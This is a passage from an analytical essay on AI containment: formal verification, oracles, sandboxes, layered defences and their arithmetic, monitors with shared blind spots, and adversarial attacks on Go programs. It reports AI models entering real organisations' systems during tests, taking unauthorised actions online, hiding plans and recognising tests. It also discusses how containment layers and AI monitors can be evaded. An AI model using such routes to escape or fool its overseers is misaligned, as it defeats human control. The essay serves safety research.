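They could do better by refusing anything they can't verify. Then a program designed to confuse the checker wouldn't run. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding extensions to the core of an operating system, which admits only extensions it can prove safe. Such a checker also rejects harmless programs. That may be acceptable, but the share it rejects can rise quickly. In an experiment on very simple machines, the crudest safe rule admitted 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

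### A message that no intelligence can read

Mathematics can also help the weaker side. The clearest case is the one-time pad, an old cipher in which the sender and receiver share a secret string of random letters as long as the message and use it only once.

Suppose the message is HALT and the random key is XQCM. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, add each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtract 26 from any total above 25.

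| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | H (7) | A (0) | L (11) | T (19) |
| Key | X (23) | Q (16) | C (2) | M (12) |
| Total | 30 | 16 | 13 | 31 |
| Sent | E (4) | Q (16) | N (13) | F (5) |

The receiver subtracts the key from EQNF and gets HALT.

A superintelligence that intercepts EQNF can try all 26⁴ = 456,976 possible keys in an instant, but this doesn't help. The key XQCM gives HALT, QBJS gives OPEN, and IQFM gives WAIT. Every possible four-letter message appears under exactly one key, and all the keys were equally likely. If m is a possible message and c is the text it intercepted, then by Bayes' rule:

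P(m | c) = P(m) × P(key = c − m) / P(c) = P(m) × (1/26⁴) / (1/26⁴) = P(m)

If the AI thought before the interception that there was a 70% chance of HALT, it should still think so afterwards. Its intelligence may have helped it reach that estimate, but the intercepted letters contain no information about the message except its length.

The proof assumes people use the pad properly. If they use the same key twice, an eavesdropper can subtract one coded message from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two original messages. American codebreakers read Soviet messages in the 1940s because the Soviets had issued some pad pages twice. An AI could also photograph the key or bribe the person who holds it.

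Most encryption in everyday use gives a weaker guarantee. Breaking it would take far too long by any known method, but nobody has proved that no faster method exists, and a superintelligence might find one.

A one-time pad only hides information, but a secret can also restrict what an AI does. If a lock opens only to a random 20-digit code and allows three attempts, even a superintelligence has a three in 10²⁰ chance of guessing the code. The AI would have to look for a flaw in the lock instead.

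### Checking a proof is easier than finding one

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than to find, just as it takes a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051 but much longer to find those factors given only 8,051. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. A checker can test the lines one at a time without understanding why the proof works.

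*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A program that checks Metamath proofs takes only 300 lines of code, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, so finding the right one may take great ingenuity.

This means people can use a proof from an AI they neither trust nor understand, without having to follow the proof. If the AI cheats, one of the lines will fail the check. People still have to trust the checker and the computer it runs on, and understand the statement the AI has proved.

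### Proposals for provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want to build a system of defence on this. An AI would write software together with a proof that the software meets rules chosen by humans, and powerful hardware would run only software with a valid proof. The AI could write the code and the proof but never the checker. If terrorists tried to use an AI to make a virus, the data centre would not run an uncertified AI, and the DNA synthesis machine would reject an order without a proof of safety.

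They argue that mathematical proof is the only path to safety. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But people not having a proof doesn't mean that none exists. A system might be safe even though the proof is too long for anyone to find. And where there is a flaw, the AI still has to be able to reach it.

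*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right or, failing that, an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

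The guarantee weakens as the proof covers more steps, because the model could be wrong at any of them. If the chance of error is at most ε at each step, the probability that the AI stays safe for n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, that lower bound is 99% over 10,000 steps but only about 37% over a million.

A more modest proposal is to verify the software that contains the AI instead of the AI itself. Moon and Varshney (2026) did this in *Containment Verification* for PocketFlow, a small piece of software that carries out an AI agent's requests. They proved that PocketFlow, which accepts only four kinds of request, will read files only in one folder, use only approved tools and stop after a set number of steps. The proof allows the AI to make any request, so it holds however clever or hostile the AI is.

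This also answers much of what Alfonseca and colleagues say about restricted programs, because the box can be simple enough to verify even if the AI inside it is not. But Moon and Varshney point out that the guarantee weakens as the box permits a wider range of requests. If one of the permitted requests is "run any command", the proof guarantees very little.

Formal verification used to require a great deal of expert work, which was a serious obstacle, but the amount of work is now falling. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal description and the proof, and the checks took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each part of the program. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also predicts that AI coding agents will make verification practical for much more of the infrastructure that AI systems run on.

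### What the proofs leave out

Before anyone can prove that a system is safe, somebody has to write down what "safe" means. This is easy for a rule such as "never read files outside this folder". It is much harder for a rule that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

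AI can help write specifications, but it makes mistakes that are hard to spot. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when AI systems translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often mean the wrong thing. Moon and Varshney found a particularly bad case in one of their test programs. Their template had no entry for the actions that mattered, and the AI that wrote the specification left the nearest entry blank. The resulting rule required only that every item on an empty list be permitted, which is always true. The proof passed every check even though the specification did not restrict those actions.

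The model of the world can be wrong too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act in the physical world, notes that a verified program can still act unsafely if its sensor readings are misleading or an action has an unexpected effect. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) says that proof checking has almost no gap between the model and the world, because the formal rules are all of the world that matters. Biology is at the other extreme. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. If that is even roughly right, the DNA synthesis machine that Tegmark and Omohundro imagine would have to refuse nearly every order.

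Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, and that if the AI can model the world well enough to do this, its keepers can too. But the keepers need a model that covers every plan the AI might try, while the AI needs to predict only the part of the world that its own plan depends on. The keepers also need to be able to understand their model.

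Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which computers operate, and would have the specification require the AI to stay within those conditions. I find this mostly convincing for a computer in a vault. Bugs in ordinary software are a more immediate worry. The proof for PocketFlow doesn't cover the operating system underneath, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed flaw in Linux that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

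The proof doesn't cover people either. A verified box controls which files an AI can open, but not how the AI's words affect whoever reads them. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AIs to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, so they want hardware to enforce the rules without relying on small groups of guards. But they also want people to be able to change the rules, for example by voting, and an AI could try to influence the voters.

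These guarantees apply only where people have installed the verified system. An AI that has already escaped would be running on other people's computers, and almost none of those require a proof before they run a program. Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring every maker of powerful hardware to build in the check, which would take worldwide agreement and years of manufacturing before the escape. Someone who starts writing a countermeasure after the escape could still prove some things about their own program, such as that it will never delete a hospital's records, but could not prove that it will find every copy of the AI.

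## The case for attempting containment that might fail

Most researchers who want to contain AI claim only that a fallible defence is still worth having, and some doubt it would last long. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, find it "only moderately promising" to confine an AI to answering questions, and they expect this to work for a short time at best. They still want people to study it, because the stakes are enormous and giving an AI good goals looks very hard.

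Several independent reasons support attempting containment even if it might fail. AI may remain only slightly more capable than people for a long time, delay may be valuable in itself, a failed escape may alert the people containing the AI, and those people may have more computers and better tools than it does.

### Machines that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They recommended always taking physical precautions, such as isolating the machine, but thought these would not be enough. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an AI that is free to act, but would still be dangerous.

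An oracle might use its answers to bribe or blackmail its supervisor, or give advice that changes the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) makes the pessimistic assumption that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would get it out, and proposes two ways to use it anyway.

One containment method is to reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose people ask it for tomorrow's copper price. A random device seals one answer in a hundred, and the next day a program scores the sealed answer against the real price. The other 99 answers earn nothing, so an oracle whose only goal is a high score gains nothing by using them to manipulate readers. It can't tell beforehand which answers the device will seal, so it has to make all of them accurate. This works only for questions that people can check without reading the oracle's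 answer, and only if the oracle really has no goal besides its score.

The other way is to make the oracle choose from a short list of answers that people have already judged safe. A choice from 1,000 answers carries about 10 bits of information, which is far too little for a blueprint or a persuasive plea. But this oracle can't explain a cure for cancer that nobody has thought of.

### Testing an AI that might attack the test

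Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argue on more practical grounds in *The AGI Containment Problem* that developers have to run an AI to find out whether it is safe, but running it may be dangerous. Developers therefore need a contained place to test it, even if they don't plan to contain it permanently.

Their example is a human-level AI that developers train to get the highest possible score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game, which makes it possible to reach 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the score field. But the software that reports the score to the AI may convert it to a format with room for larger numbers. The AI could then score even higher by breaking out of the simulated console and onto the server that runs it. There it might discover the internet and other games of *Mario* with low scores. It could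 do all this without being hostile to anyone.

A container has to do more than disconnect the server from the internet. It also has to stop the AI from sending radio signals by varying its computations, and from reading deleted files left on the disk. It has to prevent the AI from altering the logs, so that programmers can see what it actually computed. The AI must be unable to remove its tripwires or inspect them in detail, and the keepers must be able to restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.

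Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all these requirements, and every existing tool they considered had holes. Even a program in a language designed to prevent memory errors could use RowHammer, a technique that corrupts a computer's memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring parts of it. But they thought that combining several imperfect tools could go a long way towards solving the problem in practice. They repeated the case for ordinary security tools in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017).

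Babcock and colleagues also wanted containers that developers would use. They sorted methods into light, medium and heavy by how much they slow the work or limit the AI. An off switch within easy reach is light, while allowing the AI only multiple-choice answers is heavy. Most earlier proposals were heavy, and a company racing its competitors would probably ignore them. A light container that every company uses could prevent more harm than a heavy one that none uses. But they doubted that light containment would be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself.

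### While the gap is small

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) accepts, as Bostrom does, that boxing may be useful while an AI is still limited. Its value depends on how long AI stays limited enough for boxing to work.

The best-known argument that people will stay in control comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like "a separate species". They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they expect people's power to grow as AI improves.

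On this view, an AI gets its power mostly from people. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system that much access until it had done well in less important jobs, where a machine that followed instructions so literally would soon fail. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous, much as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They think companies have a commercial reason to control AI, because a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using.

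Most of the controls they have in mind are familiar, such as audits, monitoring, giving each program only the access it needs, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. They doubt that people who are careful about what they hand over to AI will ever face one so much more powerful than themselves, and they don't claim that these controls would contain a superintelligence.

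*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first. But it argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies, and it calls the idea of controlling AI without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong".

The paperclip reply also depends on a dangerous AI failing early and openly. An AI that hid its plans, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, would do well in the junior jobs. Slow adoption also protects an AI company less than a hospital, because the company's engineers start using a new model before anyone else has it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

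The period in which the gap is small may also be getting shorter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimates that Anthropic's Claude models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's researchers think most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. If that rate continues, progress that would have taken four years will take two.

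### What a delay is worth

If a container has a 2% chance of failing each month, it has about a 78% chance of holding for a year (0.98¹²) and about a 30% chance of holding for five years (0.98⁶⁰). It couldn't be relied on to hold a superintelligence forever, but researchers who needed one more year to work out how to make the AI safe would much rather have it than not.

The delay helps only if nobody else releases a similar AI in the meantime. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out that governments would have to enforce even a foolproof method of control worldwide, against those with military or commercial reasons to ignore it. If a competitor is six months behind and uses no container, a perfect container in the leading laboratory delays the danger by about six months.

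Babcock and colleagues argued for starting work on containment before the AI exists, because software usually needs years of development and inspection before anyone trusts it with safety, and agreeing on industry standards takes a long time. A team that starts early also has more time to fix a first attempt that fails.

### The arithmetic of layers

Babcock and colleagues recommend defence in depth, in which the AI has to break through one layer before it can attack the next. For example, a system might have a filter that blocks suspicious requests, a sandbox that restricts which files the AI can reach, and a monitor that watches for anything the first two have missed. If each layer misses 10% of escape attempts and the misses are independent, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attempts get past all three.

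A countermeasure that stops 99.9% of escape attempts can still fail if the AI tries many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, the AI has about a 1% chance of escaping within 10 attempts and a 50% chance within 693, and it is almost certain to escape within 10,000.

| | One attempt | 10 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
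|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| Each missing 10%, with a shared blind spot of 2% | 2.05% | 19% | Almost 100% |
| Independent layers, each missing 90% | 72.9% | 99.9998% | Almost 100% |

Now suppose all three layers run on the same operating system, and 2% of attempts exploit a flaw in it that defeats them all. Each layer still misses 10% of attempts overall, so an engineer who tests the layers one at a time will notice no difference. Of the other 98% of attempts, each layer misses about 8.2%, and only about 0.05% get past all three. Adding the 2% gives a total of 2.05%, which is about 20 times worse than before. Adding more layers can't bring the total below 2% if they have the same flaw.

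Even this overstates the strength of the defence, because it treats the AI's attempts as random, when an AI that discovers the flaw can use it every time.

A much more capable AI might raise each layer's miss rate from 10% to 90%, which would leave the three layers almost useless against it. It would get past all three on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of attempts, and its chance of failing ten times in a row would be about one in 470,000. To bring its success rate per attempt back to 0.1%, the keepers would need 66 independent layers, each with a 90% miss rate.

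Some layers of containment stay as strong when the AI gets cleverer. Long random codes stay just as hard to guess, and formally verified software keeps whatever guarantees it has. Keepers who expect the AI's lead over them to grow should rely on these layers as much as they can. A monitor that judges whether the AI's behaviour looks suspicious is much less reliable, because a cleverer AI will be better at looking innocent.

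### Stopping after a failed attempt

These calculations assume that the keepers let the AI keep trying, but sensible keepers would switch it off the first time they caught it. If they notice a fraction d of the failed attempts, the chance that the AI ever escapes is p / (p + (1 − p)d), however many times it is willing to try. With three independent layers that each miss 10%, that chance is about 0.2% if the keepers notice half of the failures, and about 9% if they notice only one in a hundred. Perhaps the best reason to use containment that might fail is that the AI may be switched off before it can make its 10,000 attempts.

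Against the stronger AI it hardly matters how much they notice, because nearly three quarters of first attempts succeed.

A clever AI might also avoid failed attempts by waiting for a good opportunity. Its keepers would then see no attempts, just as they would if the AI were safe.

Engineers can use what they learn from failures against later systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during three cybersecurity tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to its practices. Governments can learn from failures too. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the Hugging Face intrusion.

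But people have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth intrusion, in January. The company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic also traced the intrusions partly to its models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in documents about earlier models, but the intrusions still happened.

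The tests also show how several layers of containment can be reduced to one. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks, because they would have spoiled the test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which made real targets look like part of the exercise. That left the isolation of the test environment as the main barrier, and someone had misconfigured it.

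### More computers and more helpers

The keepers of a boxed AI decide how much computing power it gets, and they can keep far more for themselves and use much of it to run other AIs as guards. After the fourth intrusion came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes a transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 380 years to review them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

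This is an advantage that earlier writers on containment could only speculate about. Its weakness is that Claude was checking Claude. If a model doesn't recognize that its action is harmful, a similar model reading the transcript may not recognize it either, which is the shared blind spot from the table. Keepers can reduce the problem by using guards from a different developer, though these may have learned from much of the same text.

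Encryption can also give keepers firm control over what leaves the box. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions a proposal to run an AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The AI's predictions and actions would also be scrambled, and a person with the key would decide which ones to unscramble. Encryption wouldn't help the keepers judge whether a message is safe to read, though, and it would make computation much slower.

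### Opening the box to use what is in it

People build AI because they want something from it. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that a perfectly leakproof box was "impossible, or at least pointless". Every channel that makes an AI more useful also gives it another way to cause trouble. An AI that picks from a list can do very little harm. One that writes essays can try to persuade its readers, and one that writes software can hide a flaw in the code. An AI with internet access can act without waiting for a person. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic reports that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

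Nearly all the pressure on a company with a boxed AI is to open more channels. If the AI could earn billions by running other companies' software, the revenue lost to each month of caution is obvious, while the risk is hard to see. The longer the box holds, the safer it seems to let the AI do a little more. Babcock and colleagues hoped to get around this with containers cheap enough for competing companies to accept, but a company that adopted one would still be tempted to loosen it.

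A container can also make people overconfident. Suppose that without one, a company has a 10% chance of building a dangerous AI and a 50% chance of disaster if it does, for an overall risk of 5%. A container cuts the chance of disaster if the AI is built to 10%, but it reassures the company so much that the chance of building the AI rises to 80%. The overall risk rises to 8%, even though the container works well. These figures are invented but plausible.

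Safeguards can fail for a long time while people still trust them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, highlights Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap, unnoticed by the company at the time, in the classifiers that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

The usual argument for attempting containment that might fail is that companies are building powerful AI anyway, so a container can only lower the risk. This is a convincing reason to contain existing models. It is less convincing for the next, more capable model, because a company can cite its record of containment to justify building it.

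### METR's review of Anthropic

METR has tried to find out what is keeping today's AI companies safe. It published a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misalignment, meaning AIs pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment at "low", up from "very low" in its previous assessment. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company is less confident in its safeguards where the threat is worse. It thinks they are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model is misaligned in ways Anthropic knows about, or only in certain situations. It thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model is secretly misaligned in nearly everything it does, which is much closer to the case in the films.

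Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

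The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. Their verdict also supports only part of the case for containment. They found that the gap was still small enough to keep people fairly safe, not that the containment was strong. As the models improve, people will have to rely more on the safeguards, which METR trusted least.

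The models may already be getting close to that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Among the limitations of its own assessment, Anthropic lists that its models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in every test, so tests of its abilities, its motives and the monitoring could all mislead Anthropic at once.

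## Experiments that pit people against a stronger opponent

METR thought today's models were fairly safe mainly because they are not capable enough to be very dangerous. How long that lasts depends partly on how quickly people's chances against an AI fall as the capability gap grows. Nobody can test this against a superintelligence, but people can play as often as they like against chess and Go programs, which have been far better than any human for years. Enthusiasts have also acted out the conversation between a boxed AI and its keeper, and researchers have recently measured how well real AIs change people's minds.

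### How much an extra queen is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which turn a difference in skill into an expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If the opponent's rating is d points higher, a player's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

This comes to 24% against someone 200 points stronger and 9% against someone 400 points stronger. A chess master is rated about 2200. Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, is rated a little over 2850, and the program Stockfish 14 is rated about 3550.

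An amateur rated about 1100 should therefore score roughly one point per 1.3 million games against Stockfish. One such amateur removed some of Stockfish's pieces before each game, which chess players call giving odds, to find out how much extra material would make up the difference.

When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won only about half the time. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before the amateur drew one, and the amateur needed about 30 more games to get a win, a win rate of roughly 2%. With an extra knight, the amateur never won.

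The rook result is surprising, because by the usual count a rook is worth five pawns and two bishops are worth six. The amateur's explanation was that a rook starts in the corner and is most useful near the end of the game. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the missing material. An advantage that takes time to use is worth less than it looks, and this applies to several of humanity's advantages over an escaped AI, such as armies and governments.

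With the extra queen, the amateur avoided obvious blunders and swapped pieces at every opportunity. The amateur started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides had lost all their bishops and knights, the lead was 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

### Engines that train to play from behind

Stockfish was an easy opponent for this test. It chooses moves by assuming that the other player will find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so its search gives little preference to moves that would confuse a human.

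The Leela odds bots are versions of the chess program Leela Chess Zero trained to play with pieces missing. According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they train against neural networks that imitate human players, so they learn where people tend to go wrong. They keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes.

This makes an enormous difference. With an extra queen, a human now has to be about as strong as an international master, rated around 2400, to break even against Leela in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. By the Elo formula, someone that strong would drop about one point in every 1,800 games against the amateur who easily beat Stockfish.

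Some of this is due to the speed of blitz, so a tournament in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gave the humans much more time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and earned prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to 12 games at once. In the 31 games it started without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5.

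Leela scored 71% against players whose average rating was 2166. A player normally has to be about 155 points stronger than the opposition to score 71%, so Leela performed at about 2321 while a rook down. Against the titled players it performed at 2417. These figures may be a little low, because many of the humans were aged 12 to 23 and young players are often better than their ratings.

The humans who won had to play almost perfectly. Lichess, the site that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy score by comparing their moves with Stockfish's. Nobody beat Leela with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

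Extra thinking time helped the humans a lot. In blitz games against some of the world's top 50 grandmasters, Leela had performed at a rating of about 2909 without a rook, nearly 600 points better than in Jerusalem. A 600-point improvement would take a human player from scoring 3% against an opponent to scoring half. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight.

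A much larger set of games comes from Lichess, where the bots had played just over a million by 6 December 2025. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts games against one of them by handicap, time limit and the human's rating, but its author suspects the results overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who lose keep trying. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse.

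Even a specialist chess engine loses if it starts with too few pieces. One commenter there, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when the engine started without its bishops and knights. Near the end, Leela had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger. This resembles the approach to containment that leaves an AI so few options that its keepers can check them all.

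In 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the chess engine Leela's bots on his home computers, offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead of Leela over 30 blitz games. Leela played without its queen, and the human played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave the humans an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. The runner-up lost 32 to 25.

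So a large enough advantage in resources can beat a very large advantage in ability. But an estimate of the necessary advantage will be far too low if it is based on an opponent with no particular skill at beating humans. The necessary advantage also grows as the opponent improves. The commenter who described Leela's training said the engine had gained hundreds of Elo points in about a year.

Chess differs from a contest with an escaped AI in ways that mostly favour the human player. The two sides take turns, so thinking faster doesn't give a player more moves, whereas in the open world it would. Leela can't take extra pieces from other games, but an escaped AI might steal more computers. The human can also lose without harm and try again. The amateur needed about 50 attempts to win once with an extra rook, and even Xiong needed a day of practice. On the other hand, chess players aren't allowed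 to unplug their opponent or ask another engine for help.

### A hole in a Go champion

Go players have beaten a superhuman program without a head start. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

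The attacking program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacking program won 97% of 1,000 games against a KataGo setting that plays well above the level of the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, a search that would take a good home computer more than an hour per move.

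The attacker is bad at Go and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats the world's best professionals. As in rock-paper-scissors, no player beats all the others.

Wang and colleagues found the flaw by having the attacking program play KataGo over and over. The program could get the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but had no access to the numbers inside it. It first found a way to make KataGo end the game too early. This attack took only 0.13% as much computing to develop as KataGo's own training, but it worked only when KataGo did little or no looking ahead. The researchers blocked it with a simple rule, and the attacker then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

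They ran the search again on the repaired version, and this time it found the ring. The second search took 14% as much computing as KataGo's training, or about six years on one of the graphics processors they used.

People could then use the flaw without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from records of the program's games. On a public Go server, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose.

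Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, a different Go program. The attacking program won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero because it chose its moves as if Leela Zero would respond like KataGo. A person who understood the attack could adapt it much better.

This is very close to a film ending, in that a person working alone exploits something a machine has missed and beats it, though it is far better than any human. But the person didn't discover the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before their program did.

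### Trying to close the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in a small share of its training games. The original attack soon stopped working and lost all 50 games in one test against a 2023 version of KataGo. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games against that version playing at a stronger setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had gone on for much longer. The second was nine rounds of training KataGo and an attacker against each other. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the old type was causing the weakness. They trained a new attacker against each defended program. The table gives the results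 for ring attacks alongside the earlier results. "Search" is roughly the number of positions the defending program examines before each move.

| Defending program | Search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
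| KataGo, May 2024, with further training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' online collection of games. The May 2024 version was not necessarily easier to beat than the December 2023 version, because the two faced different attackers.

The defences made attacks harder, and stopping any one fixed attack took little computing. But Tseng and colleagues could still train new attackers, usually with much less computing than had gone into training the defender. They also found an attack that didn't use a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo used a modest search setting, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

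Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one. KataGo's developer points out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, that even the attack on the vision transformer targets ring-shaped groups. The variations look nearly the same to a human, and people can easily explain the danger to a novice, but KataGo didn't learn the general pattern even from a great many examples.

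Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would know its own weaknesses better than we do. KataGo shows that a program can be far better than people at a task without that knowledge. But KataGo can't think about why it lost, as a more general AI could. Nobody knows whether such an AI would find all its own weaknesses before its opponents did.

The attackers in these experiments also had three advantages that someone fighting an escaped AI might not have: a copy of their opponent to practise on, the chance to fail thousands of times without consequences, and an opponent that never changed while they were training. An AI's developers could practise on a saved copy, but the escaped AI might no longer match it, and if the developers' first attack failed, the AI could warn its other copies.

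Pelrine's win against Leela Zero suggests a partial way around this, since an attack people develop on one AI can work on a similar one. But both AIs have to share the flaw, and the person exploiting it has to understand it well enough to adapt.

The same result is a problem for using AIs as guards. If KataGo still has weaknesses after years of repair, an AI that monitors another AI probably has similar ones. A boxed AI could find and exploit them if it had a copy of its monitor or enough chances to probe it.

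### The AI-box games

Many containment schemes also have a human guard, and Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could talk its way past one. In 2002 he offered to demonstrate this by playing the AI himself. He and a volunteer "gatekeeper" would talk in a private text chat for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper $10 if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end.

Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the first two games. The main ones are:

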